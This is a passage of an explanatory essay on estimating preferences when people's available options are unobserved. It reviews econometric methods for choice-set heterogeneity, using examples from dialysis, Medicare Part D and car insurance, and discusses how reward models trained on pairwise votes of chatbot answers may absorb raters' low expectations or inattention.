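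The barred job is still an easier problem than the theorem suggests. The theorem is about what can be inferred from behaviour alone, but a designer can also look for the office's hiring rule in personnel records or rejected applications, or ask the manager. None of this requires a theory of how the woman reasons.

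## Estimating which options people had

Managers do not always write down a rule like the one in the invented village, and they may apply it to only some women. A designer who finds nothing in the personnel records has to estimate from the choices themselves how many women could have had the clerical job. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because data usually show only what each person ended up with, not which products a shopper overlooked, which colleges rejected an applicant or which clinics had run out of places.

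Many of their methods start from a model that the economist Charles Manski proposed in 1977. It splits a choice into two stages: a person gets a set of options, by whatever process, and then picks from that set according to her tastes. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, write it as

$$s_j(p) = \sum_{C \ni j} \pi_C(p)\, s^*_j(p \mid C)$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of people who choose option $j$, and $p$ is the prices (or pay) of all the options. $\pi_C$ is the probability that a person's set of options is $C$, and $s^*_j(p \mid C)$ is the probability that she picks $j$ from that set. The sum runs over every set that contains $j$. A logit model can be used for $s^*_j(p \mid C)$. The platform's model is the special case in which everybody has the full set with probability 1.

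### Two explanations for the same shares

Suppose the office is now willing to hire 20% of the village women, perhaps because the manager waives the rule for families he knows. Tastes are unchanged, with the clerical job worth 3, piecework 1 and no paid work 0. The women with access take the clerical job 84% of the time, so about 17% of all the women hold it.

| | Women with access (20%) | Women without access (80%) | Whole village | Full-access model, clerical job worth −0.28 |
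|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical job | 84.4% | 0% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Piecework | 11.4% | 73.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| No paid work | 4.2% | 26.9% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

The last column comes from a model in which every woman can take the clerical job and values it at −0.28. It matches all three shares exactly, and would still do so if the village had a million women. Other combinations of access and value fit equally well, such as 50% access with a value of 0.64, or 17% access with a value of about 6.2. The shares rule out only access below 16.9%, since a woman can't hold a job that wasn't available to her.

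The explanations lead to different advice. If 20% have access and the office drops its rule, the share of clerks rises from 17% to 84%. If everyone already has access, dropping the rule changes nothing, and the platform has no reason to send more clerical adverts.

Suppose the office raises clerical pay enough to add 1 to the job's value. In the full-access model, the share of clerks rises to about 36%, because every woman can respond. With 20% access it rises only to about 19%, because most women still cannot get the job and most of those who can already have it. A designer who sees 19% can reject the full-access model. Identifying the right explanation requires a change like this one, for which rival explanations predict different results.

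The pay rise is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the designer has to know that it was worth 1. A rise worth only 0.13 would also take the full-access model from 17% to 19%. Changes in the piece rate could show what pay is worth, since they move women between piecework and no paid work, and both of these are open to everybody. A harder problem is that tastes may differ. Suppose all the women have access, but 20% of them value the clerical job at 3 and the rest at −6. This model also predicts 17% before the pay rise and 19% after it.

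A change in access can distinguish these last two explanations. Suppose the manager goes on leave and his deputy hires from 40% of the women. If limited access had kept women out of clerical jobs, the share of clerks should double to 34%. If the other women dislike office work, it should stay at 17%. So the designer needs either a suitable change in circumstances or an assumption that rules out some explanations in advance. The methods below differ in which they use.

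### Records of who could choose what

Sometimes records show which options people had for part of the data. A shop's stock log, for example, shows which products had run out when a customer bought something. Conlon and Mortimer's work on stock-outs, which Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cite, treats the sets of available options as known in some periods. In the village, the equivalent record would be the office's list of women it was willing to hire. Among those women, choices split 84 to 11 to 4, and ordinary logit estimation gives the clerical job its correct value of 3.

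To apply that value to the whole village, the designer has to assume that the listed women have the same tastes as the others. *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) reports that a version of this assumption is used throughout empirical work. This version allows people's options to depend on many things, but not on their unrecorded tastes. If the manager waived the rule for women who pleaded with him, the list would over-represent those who most wanted office work, and the value of 3 would be too high for the rest.

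Records of what people noticed are weaker evidence of their options than records of what was available to them. Researchers have asked shoppers which products they considered and tracked their eye movements as they chose. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, citing Xavier Gabaix, advise treating eye movements and search rank as correlates of consideration, not direct measures of it. The platform's log of clicks on adverts is the same kind of evidence, and it also cannot show whether the office would have hired the woman who clicked.

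Kawaguchi, Uetake and Watanabe infer which products people consider from cases where a single product was unavailable, with the aim of improving product recommendations. Their method assumes that price does not affect this. That assumption fails if people look at a product because its price is low.

### Variables that move access but not taste

When there is no record of the options people had, a variable that shifts access can stand in for it. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, prove that a designer also needs a second variable unless she makes stronger assumptions about tastes and option sets. The first must affect people's option sets but not their tastes, and the second must affect their tastes but not their option sets. The model is not identified if either is missing.

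In the village, the access shifter is not enough. Suppose the manager's leave doubles the share of clerks from 17% to 34%. Access may have risen from 20% to 40% with the job worth 3, or from 40% to 80% with the job worth about 1. A free bus to town can separate these two cases because it makes the job more attractive without changing whom the office hires. If the bus adds 3 to the job's value under the usual manager, the share of clerks rises to about 20% in the first case and 37% in the second. Once a job is attractive enough, nearly everybody who can have it takes it, so the share levels off at the access rate.

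Agarwal and Somaini applied their method to kidney dialysis in California. Patients typically need several hours of treatment three times a week, and clinics have limited machines, nurses and places. Medicare, the US public insurer, covers nearly everyone with kidney failure, so patients' choices are limited mostly by whether a clinic will take them. The access shifter is how far a clinic's caseload is above or below its estimated target when the patient starts treatment. The taste shifter is the distance from the patient's home to the clinic. Clinics are less likely to admit new patients when their caseload is unusually high, and patients travel further when the clinics near them are unusually full.

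In the model, each patient goes to the best clinic that accepts her. A clinic's decision can depend on unrecorded traits of the patient, including ones that also affect her preferences. This matters for deprivation, because an office may turn away the women who most want the job. The main practical obstacle is the number of possible sets of clinics that might accept a patient, since 20 clinics allow over a million combinations. Agarwal and Somaini avoid adding them all up by using a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing plausible sets given the current guess at patients' tastes and drawing plausible tastes given those sets.

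They estimate that patients have only a 59.1% chance of acceptance at their first-choice clinic. A model that ignored the refusals would treat capacity as popularity, as the job platform did, and rate the largest clinics as the most desirable. Adding the caseload to the model as one more thing patients might dislike doesn't solve this, because it gives biased estimates of where patients go when they can't have their first choice.

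The result depends on the assumption that a clinic's caseload doesn't affect how much patients want to go there. Agarwal and Somaini use only short-term variation in caseload and control for each clinic's lasting qualities, so clinics that are always full because they are good don't bias the result. But a patient who avoids a clinic because it is unusually crowded that month would look like one the clinic had turned away.

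Policy changes can also alter which options people have. The English National Health Service used to restrict patients' choice of hospital, but a 2006 reform required that patients be offered five hospitals when their doctor referred them (*Patient Choice*, in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, 2024). *Free to choose?* (Gaynor, Propper and Seiler, 2016) estimated a demand model that explicitly includes the removal of the restriction. It found that patients responded more to clinical quality after the reform, which led to a modest fall in mortality and a substantial gain in patients' welfare. It also found evidence that hospitals improved their quality in response. A preference learner trained on the earlier referrals would probably have inferred that patients cared little about quality.

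The reform came in stages. The online appendix by Gaynor and colleagues describes a pilot between July 2002 and November 2003, in which heart patients who had waited more than six months could change hospital to get treatment sooner. Treating these years as fully restricted would blur the difference between the two regimes. An earlier version of the study, *Free to Choose? Reform and Demand Response in the English National Health Service*, found that the reform had more effect on sicker and better-informed patients, so an auditor who saw little change in a poorly informed group should not conclude that its members were content.

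### Uneven responses to price

In the hospital and dialysis cases, somebody else limited the options. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's own method is mainly for people who don't look at everything on offer. It needs no special shifter and relies instead on Slutsky symmetry, a property of standard choice models. If people weigh all the options, a small cut in the piece rate should move as many women into the clerical job as an equal rise in clerical pay would move out of piecework.

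Symmetry breaks if a price change also alters what people pay attention to. Suppose the invented office will hire anybody, but women sew out of habit and only 20% look at other jobs in a given year. A rise in clerical pay worth 0.1 draws about 0.2% of the women out of piecework. A cut in the piece rate worth 0.1 should have the same effect in reverse. But if the cut also prompts another 5% to look around, the share of clerks rises by 4.5 percentage points. For this kind of inattention, in which people stay with a default unless something wakes them up, the formula is

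$$\frac{\partial \log \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left[\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right]$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that a person considers all the options, $p_0$ and $s_0$ are the price and share of the default, and $p_j$ and $s_j$ are those of an alternative. The bracket is the asymmetry, and it would be zero if price had no effect on attention. The formula gives changes in attention and not its level. To get the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that everybody wakes up once the default becomes bad enough, and add up the changes back from that point. In a second version of the model, people notice each option with a separate probability that depends on that option's own price and features. A hybrid combines the two.

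They tested the second version in a laboratory, where they knew which options each student had because they set them. Each of 149 Yale students had $25 and made 50 choices from random subsets of ten university bookstore goods, at random prices. One choice, picked at random, was carried out for real. More expensive goods appeared on the screen more often, as they might in a shop that gives its most profitable products the best shelves. The researchers then used only the students' choices to try to estimate their tastes and the chance that each good had appeared.

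| | Ordinary logit, assuming all 10 goods | Consideration model (maximum likelihood) | Consideration model (indirect inference) | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of price on value, per dollar | −0.054 | −0.196 | −0.157 | −0.173 |
| Value of a seldom-shown good, relative to the tenth good | −1.41 | 1.47 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Effect of price on the chance that a good appears | Not estimated | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.15 |

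The benchmark for tastes is a logit model that uses the actual sets. Ordinary logit found less than a third of the true price effect, because students often picked expensive goods they had often seen. It also gave a low score to a good the students liked because that good rarely appeared, just as the platform did with the clerical job. The consideration models got the sign right, although their estimates for rare goods were imprecise. The test favoured these models, since the researchers generated the sets with the same model they later fitted. It shows that the method can handle real tastes, but not that it can handle sets that form in some other way.

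They also studied Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans. In a sample of 79,286 people from 2008 and 2009, 93.7% stayed with their previous year's plan, although they had an average of about 12 plans to choose from. A model that assumes people consider every plan can explain this only if adjusting to a new plan costs them the equivalent of $1,224. In the hybrid model, the estimated cost is $287, because only an estimated 15% of people look beyond their current plan in a given year.

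The two estimates give different predictions for a proposed "smart default", which would move people to the cheapest plan and let them opt out. The estimate that assumes full attention predicts that everyone would switch back, so the policy would have no effect. The hybrid model predicts that 96% of those moved would stay. Moving everybody who is not already in the cheapest plan would bring an average benefit of only $46 per person, because many would save less than it costs them to adjust. If the policy moved only the 24% whose savings exceed the adjustment cost (about $300), the benefit would average $114 across the whole sample, or $479 for each person moved.

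These figures come from simulations because nobody had tried the policy, and the simulations hold insurers' prices fixed. Moving everybody could do harm if it led many people to spend time reviewing their plans, but the targeted version was beneficial under every assumption the researchers tried. They measured benefit by cost, protection against risk and measured quality. A system builder who uses such a model to override people's inertia also has to decide what counts as a benefit.

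The method can miss restrictions that matter for deprivation. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that responses to prices stay symmetric if the options' features do not affect whether people consider them. This is true of the office's rule, which excludes 80% of the women whatever the job pays. The step that recovers the level of attention also assumes that everybody considers an option at some extreme price. With no asymmetry to add up, the method would estimate that all the women had considered the clerical job. A designer who suspects discrimination should therefore not take symmetric responses as a sign that the options were open.

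### A person's own past choices

The methods so far estimate how people came to have their sets of options, which Crawford and colleagues call "integrating over" the sets. They contrast this with "differencing out", which estimates tastes without knowing the full set. Differencing out comes from the economist Daniel McFadden and works because, in a logit model, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. A designer who knows some of the options a person had can therefore compare only those.

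Past choices show what some of those options were, since a woman who once worked as a clerk evidently had that option. Crawford and colleagues call a combination of observed choices a sufficient set if it lies inside the person's true set of options. Which choices can be included depends on how her options change. If they stay the same, everything she ever chose was available throughout. If they only grow, as when a person learns of new jobs and forgets none, only the choices she had already made are sure to be available at a given time. If neighbours share options, one woman's choices can show what another could have chosen.

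The original version of the method contained an error. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, pointed out that not every subset of the true options works, because the way the designer builds the subset can bias the estimate. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) agreed and corrected the definition in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*.

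Suppose a woman sewed in one season and worked as a clerk in the next. The original method's comparison included all four possible histories of the two jobs, including sewing twice. But if she had sewed twice, her sufficient set would have contained only sewing, so a set with both jobs rules out that history. The corrected rule compares only histories that generate the same sufficient set, which here are "sewing, then clerk" and "clerk, then sewing". Both contain the same jobs, so her lasting liking for each job cancels out, and the comparison measures only her response to things that changed between the seasons, such as pay.

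If a worker's options only grow, a third season of data helps show what she prefers. Suppose she sews in the first season and works as a clerk in the second and third. She could have done either job in the third season, so her choice to stay a clerk is evidence about which she prefers. The estimate leaves out the seasons in which she did something new.

Crawford and colleagues applied the method to chocolate bar purchases, and the correction left their conclusions essentially unchanged. The average price coefficient was −1.74 when the model assumed that people chose from all the products, −0.78 when it used sets based on past purchases, and −0.60 when it used only the last year's purchases. Assuming too many options made people look more sensitive to price in the chocolate data but less sensitive in the Yale experiment, so an auditor can't predict the direction of the error. A Hausman test,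 which checks whether two sets of options give compatible estimates, rejected the larger set in favour of past purchases at the 1% level for 65.8% of the sample. A platform could run the same test on its own assumed sets.

The method leaves out the people with the fewest options. A woman who has only ever sewed has a sufficient set with one job in it and adds nothing to the estimate, so the results describe only women who have had at least two jobs. The method also doesn't model how sets form, so it cannot estimate how many women the office turns away. Its assumption about how options change fails if an office dismisses a woman and won't take her back, because the method still counts her earlier job as an option.

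### Bounds without a model of access

A designer who trusts none of these assumptions can settle for a range of answers. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) assumes nothing about how sets form except that each contains at least a known number of options, two or more. Sets may depend on tastes in any way. If there are five options and everybody has at least three of them, whatever a person picks must be among her three favourites, because at most two better options can be missing. The share of people who choose an option therefore cannot exceed the share who rank it in their top three. The same reasoning applied to groups of options gives more inequalities, and the method keeps every description of tastes that satisfies them all.

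Suppose the designer knows that piecework in the invented village is worth 1 and that every woman there has at least two of the three options. The observed shares then allow any value for the clerical job from about −1.7 upwards, including both the true value of 3 and the full-access model's estimate of −0.28. This range is too wide to guide a recommendation, but it shows how little the designer can infer from the shares without further assumptions.

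Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to 111,890 American households choosing a car insurance deductible, the amount a household pays itself when it makes a claim. The options were $100, $200, $250, $500 and $1,000. Earlier studies that assumed households considered all the options tended to find implausibly strong risk aversion. Barseghyan and colleagues express risk aversion as a risk premium, which is how much more than the expected loss of $100 a household with average risk aversion would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Their interval runs from $62 to $307, so the data are compatible with fairly mild caution, but also with the $267 from an earlier study of Israeli car insurance. When they instead assumed that each deductible has its own probability of being in a household's set, independent of the others, the interval shrank to between $211 and $216, so nearly all of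 that precision came from the assumption.

They also found that the choices of at least 76% of households can be explained only by a limited set of options. One reason is that 15.2% chose the $200 deductible, which is almost never the best one. Lowering the deductible from $250 to $200 costs the same as lowering it from $200 to $100, so a household that finds the $50 reduction worth the price should want the $100 reduction even more. Yet more households chose $200 than chose $100 and $250 combined. Groups with lower risk and higher prices also sometimes bought more cover than others, which breaks the law of demand.

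The 76% depends on the model of taste, in which households care only about money and risk. A household that liked mid-range deductibles for some other reason would also count as having a limited set. The method also doesn't show what limited the sets. Sales agents may quote different deductibles to different customers. Some households may rule out low deductibles because they can't afford the premium, or high ones because they couldn't find the money after a crash. A designer would want to respond differently to each cause.

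Requiring at least two options also excludes some of the people who matter most. If a woman's family allows her to sew and nothing else, her choice is no evidence of her tastes, and if everybody were in her position, the method could not rule out any preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues show that the designer can allow for some people with a single option if the designer knows an upper limit on how many there are. The inequalities become weaker as that limit rises.

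### Fitting the method to the limit

The economists estimate tastes and access together, whereas inverse constrained reinforcement learning mostly assumes the reward is known. It is unclear whether any machine-learning work from 2025 or 2026 has adopted the economists' estimators. Scale is one obstacle. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl cut their insurance data to at most 17 plans per person to keep the computation manageable, while a job platform may list thousands of adverts. Recommender systems can correct for which items they have shown people, but a woman who has seen an advert may still be unable to get the job.

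For the platform, office records and changes in the manager's behaviour are the most useful evidence about a job that women are barred from, while price responses work better for a job that women overlook.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed availability | Stock logs, eligibility lists or rejected applications | People with recorded access have the same tastes as the rest | The list contains mostly those who pushed hardest to get on it |
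| Access and taste shifters (Agarwal and Somaini) | One variable that moves only access and one that moves only taste | Neither variable does the other's job | People avoid a crowded clinic, and the model counts them as refused |
| Asymmetric responses (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl) | Choices at many different prices | Attention depends on the options' prices or features, and price matters equally for every option | A ban that ignores pay leaves responses symmetric, so the estimate shows full access |
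| Sufficient sets (Crawford and colleagues) | Several choices by each person, or by people who share the same options | Logit choice or a close relative, and a known pattern in how options change | People who have only ever had one option drop out |
| Bounds (Barseghyan and colleagues) | One choice per person, with prices and other features | A known minimum number of options, and a model of taste | The range is too wide to act on, or some people had a single option |

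## Training reward models on comparisons of AI answers

A chatbot developer seems to avoid the problem of missing options. A rater reads a question and two answers, then clicks on the better one. She can choose either answer and has presumably read both, so the options the developer assumes she had are the ones she actually had.

The developer gathers thousands of these votes and fits a reward model to them. This is usually a language model adapted to read a question and an answer and return one number. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

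$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the score. This is logit choice with two options, so the higher-scoring answer is predicted to get 73% of votes when the scores differ by 1, and 95% when they differ by 3.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly from the votes, but Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this method assumes the same link between votes and scores. Training also exaggerates small leads. If 62% of raters prefer one piece of advice, a chatbot that only maximises the score will give that advice every time.

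Having few options in life can still affect people's votes on AI answers in three ways. Both answers may suggest only modest goals, people may ask only for what they think they can get, and they may vote for advice because it is familiar.

### When both answers aim low

In the invented case, the woman who sews at home now rates answers from a chatbot on her phone. She asks it what to say to the contractor about her pay. One answer suggests thanking him and accepting the rate, and the other suggests accepting the rate and sewing longer hours. She votes honestly for the first, but her vote doesn't show whether she would have preferred an answer that suggested asking for more money.

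More votes on such pairs don't help, because the formula contains only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so votes can rank answers but can't show which ones are good enough. If the chatbot later writes "ask for a higher rate", the reward model has to estimate a score from whatever that answer shares with the ones she rated, such as its length or polite tone.

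*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports two audits of negotiation advice from four models, which recommended higher salaries to men than to otherwise equivalent women. The models tended to prioritise flexibility, caregiving and well-being for women, and pay and promotion for men. A woman who compares two such answers may therefore be choosing between two low salary figures. The audits did not examine the cause of this pattern, which the models may have learned from ordinary text rather than from people's comparisons of answers.

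A rating scale can show that every answer is poor. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers. Each person saw up to four answers to an opening question and moved a slider for each one between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. If all the answers are bad, the scores bunch at the low end, which a ranking would hide. Researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse. The researchers concede that the slider adds noise and that its scores are harder to compare between people. (Satisfaction scores also depend on what a person expects, which is a problem in its own right.)

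### Questions that nobody asks

The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the question as well as the answer. If the woman believes the office will never hire her, she will ask how to sew collars faster instead of how to apply for the clerical job, and the reward model will learn to recognise good advice on collars.

Bassignana and Cercas Curry (2025), in *The AI Gap*, surveyed 1,000 people from different socioeconomic backgrounds and collected 6,482 prompts they had given to language models. The groups differed in how often they used the models, for which tasks, on which topics and in what style. For instance, poorer people wrote more concretely. Low expectations would produce such differences, but so would different jobs, schooling and needs, and the survey does not separate these causes.

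Other data give mixed evidence on whether people from different backgrounds ask chatbots about different topics. In PRISM, 11% of the links that Kirk and colleagues tested between participants' characteristics and their topics were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. But Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found no difference in topics between the least educated raters and the rest in Community Alignment, another dataset of votes on chatbot answers. Topic labels are broad, though, and could hide differences. For example, "How do I ask for a raise?" and "How do I live on this wage?" could both count as questions about pay.

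The instructions raters receive may matter more than their backgrounds. Kirk and colleagues found that people talked more about job searches, relationships and religion when asked to discuss something that represented their values, and more about recipes, travel and popular culture when they could discuss anything. A developer could therefore ask raters for questions about work they would like to do, but a woman who has never heard of a job still could not ask about it.

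### A bonus for familiar advice

Xing's model concerns raters who don't weigh both answers fully. Economists call the underlying idea rational inattention: people have limited attention, so they spend it where it is cheap or seems worthwhile. In the model, the log odds of a vote (the logarithm of the chance of choosing $y_1$ divided by the chance of choosing $y_2$) are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\big(R(y_1) - R(y_2)\big)$$

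$R$ is the value the rater would give each answer after weighing everything relevant. $\beta$ measures the rater's attention, and when it is zero, the vote carries no information about value. The tilt $\eta$ covers anything else that affects the vote, such as the order of the answers, their format or the rater's prior beliefs.

Suppose attention is the same for every pair and the tilt comes from a bonus $b$ that belongs to each answer, so that $\eta = b_1 - b_2$. Then Bradley–Terry fits the votes perfectly, and the fitted score of answer $i$ is

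$$r_i = \beta R_i + b_i$$

In the invented case, "ask for the raise" is worth 2 to the woman and gets no bonus. "Accept the pay" is worth 1 but gets a bonus of 1.5 because she has heard that advice all her life. With attention at 1, the fitted scores are 2 for asking and 2.5 for accepting, so the reward model ranks accepting first. About 62% of votes from women like her go to accepting. Without the bonus, 73% would go to asking.

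If she weighed the answers twice as carefully, asking would come out ahead, 4 to 3.5. With less than 1.5 times her current care, acceptance would stay ahead. A tired rater working through a long queue of comparisons is therefore more likely to pass the advice she grew up with on to the model.

Xing's example of such a bonus is a liking for familiar formats or concise answers, and the paper does not discuss poverty. When the model is applied to the woman's pay, it is also unclear what counts as a bonus. If contractors dismiss women who ask for more, accepting may be better for her, and the value of 2 for asking is a mistake. If contractors used to do this but no longer do, her caution is out of date and the bonus is real. The votes are identical in both cases. Xing proves more generally that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of tilts fits the votes exactly. A larger reward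 model, a better prior or more votes therefore can't show which case is true.

### Looking for cycles

Xing offers a test for some distortions. The Bradley–Terry model sets the log odds between two answers equal to the difference between their scores, so the log odds around a loop, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. If an auditor finds that the observed log odds don't, no set of scores fits the votes.

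Suppose the woman's question has a third answer, "sew longer hours", worth 0 with no bonus. The table compares the case where she gives acceptance a bonus with one where nobody gives a bonus but attention is uneven. In the uneven case, which follows an example of Xing's, raters easily see that accepting is better than sewing longer (attention 2) but hardly notice why asking is better than accepting (attention 0.4) or than sewing longer (attention 0.2).

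| | Bonus for accepting | Uneven attention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for asking over accepting | 38% | 60% |
| Votes for accepting over sewing longer | 92% | 88% |
| Votes for asking over sewing longer | 88% | 60% |
| Sum of log odds round the loop | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fitted scores: ask, accept, sew longer | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.98, 1.11, 0 |

With uneven attention, a majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted scores still rank accepting above asking. The loop does not cancel, so the auditor gets a warning. The auditor gets no warning in the bonus case, because the 1.5 that acceptance gains against sewing longer cancels the 1.5 that asking loses against acceptance. Any bonus that belongs to the answer itself cancels in this way, so a loop that cancels doesn't rule out a shared habit of preferring modest advice.

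Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The public dataset holds 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Loops that fail to cancel accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and 4.2% or more about 0.8% of the time.

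The result is evidence against one score per model explaining the votes, but the misfit is small. When ties count as half a win each, chance alone would produce a misfit at least this large 6% of the time, and when sparsely compared pairs are also included, the evidence of a misfit disappears. Xing adds that the votes pool many people and questions, so loops could arise even if everybody paid full attention. The test also compared whole models rather than pieces of advice, so it doesn't measure whether anyone favours low aims.

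Response times may add what the votes lack. Xing also analysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer, while people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can't adapt to a new person's reward from two-way votes alone, but can if it also has response times. It is less clear that response times would expose a bonus, because a woman who quickly clicks "accept the pay" may do so out of strong preference or just out of habit.

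### Learning the value or its surface

Even when votes reflect a sound reason, the system may instead learn something that happened to accompany it. Suppose the woman always picks the answer that keeps her income safe, and that answer always happens to have a modest tone. A good system should predict that she'd choose a confident answer over a modest one if the confident answer kept her income safe and the modest one put it at risk.

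*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model learns a user's values or the surface features that accompany them. The model reads up to 40 choices by a user who always prefers options that combine one value, such as not harming others, with one surface feature, such as formal language. The rejected options combine a different value with the opposite feature. The researchers then swap the features and ask the model which option the user would choose, so it can follow the value or the surface feature but not both.

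In tests of nine models on about 105,000 questions, the models followed the underlying value 30% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and every model scored below 50%. The number of examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning.

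These numbers come from a deliberately hard case in which the value and the surface feature always occur together, though in real life they sometimes occur separately. Predicting from the surface feature can also be reasonable. The models date from April 2025 or earlier and learned from examples in the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about current systems or about reward models trained on thousands of votes. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on votes from PRISM and Community Alignment and found that the models relied too heavily on simple features, such as length and compliance with the request, when scoring unfamiliar answers. If modest advice often has a surface feature that raters like, a reward model could learn to reward the modesty too.

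### Changing the question

An easy remedy would be to ask raters something other than which answer they prefer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using pairs of routes for a delivery vehicle on a grid. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", a second answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people.

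The new wording moved both groups in the intended direction, but only the shift towards immediate outcomes was statistically significant, and it was small. In a version with random outcomes and ten people per group, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" had a significant effect on something the researchers had not tried to change. Teaching people how to judge the routes worked much better than rewording, at least when they then judged routes on the same map.

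The effects were easy to measure because the routes had known rewards, but advice about pay has no known reward. The study does suggest a question for the woman's case. If she is asked "Which answer would you follow?", she may allow for the contractor's temper, so she could instead be asked "Which would be the best advice if he could not punish you?" Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test wording of this kind, and she may find the question hard to answer if she has never known a contractor who could not punish her.

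### Who supplies the votes

Deprivation can only enter through votes if deprived people vote, and they seem to be scarce in the known pools of raters. PRISM, an effort to widen participation, recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, at £9 an hour. Kirk and colleagues say its sample still skews White, Western and educated. The survey asked about education and employment but not income, so researchers cannot use it to compare poor and rich raters directly. Kirk and colleagues describe most other feedback datasets as smaller or narrower, often drawn from crowdworkers or technology enthusiasts, with little information about who the raters were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) estimated how much African American Language appears in the public datasets behind several reward models, and the estimates were consistently low.

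The woman in the village would probably not be in any of these pools. The reward model would then learn about her situation from people with better options, and the more likely error is advice that ignores her risks. This weakens the case that her low expectations distort the scores, but the problem remains because people outside villages can have modest expectations too.

The outcome depends on who votes. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one chatbot for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average ratings across the population were higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when people compared it with three others.

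Pooling raters' comparisons hides such differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the usual model assumes all raters share the same preferences. Suppose half the raters give acceptance the bonus of 1.5 and the other half give no bonus. Asking for the raise then wins 55% of the votes, and a model fitted to them scores it 0.2 above acceptance, although one group puts it 1 above and the other 0.5 below. Describing the intended user in the prompt may not fix this. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting the models towards a group's views was not enough to correct the mismatch.

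### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested directly whether reward models learn low expectations from disadvantaged raters. Verhoeven and colleagues came closest, training a reward model on 25 different subsets of the votes so that each rater's votes were sometimes in the training data and sometimes not. In the Community Alignment dataset, the model did much worse on unseen votes from people with at most a secondary education. These raters didn't differ from the others in English proficiency, but almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. The model seems to have memorised something particular to this group, but the study doesn't show whether low expectations had any part in it.

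Comparing poor raters with rich ones would have the same weakness, because the groups differ in many ways. A better experiment would change expectations at random:

1. Recruit people in low-paid work and randomly give half of them true information about what similar workers earn, how often employers agree to a raise, and which vacancies are open to them.
2. Show both halves the same questions about pay, jobs and training, with pairs of answers in which one aims higher than the other. Mix confident and modest wording across both kinds of answer, so that tone can't stand in for ambition.
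3. Ask each person how likely she thinks the ambitious option is to succeed, and record her response times.
4. Train separate reward models on the two sets of votes, several times each, and compare the scores they give to ambitious and modest answers on new questions.
5. Train a chatbot against each reward model and ask both chatbots for salary advice. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) has a ready prompt, which asks what salary a described person should request for a given job and allows only a dollar figure in reply.

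If the reward model from the uninformed half gives ambitious answers lower scores, and its chatbot suggests lower salaries, then the raters' expectations have passed into the system. If the two models agree, either the information did not matter or the votes did not reflect it, and the third step helps to tell which. If the information raised the share of votes for asking from 38% to 45%, detecting that reliably would take about 770 independent votes in each half. In practice it would take more, because one person's votes resemble each other.

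People should also write some of their own questions, since fixed questions can't show whether the informed half would ask for more. Even then, researchers couldn't tell whether the modest advice was wrong without finding out what happened to the people who asked for the raise.

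## Using satisfaction ratings from people who expect little

Votes between two answers can't show whether either is good, so many systems also collect ratings, such as stars for a clinic or a thumb up or down for a chatbot's reply. But people often rate a service against what they expected to get, so ratings from different people may not be on a common scale.

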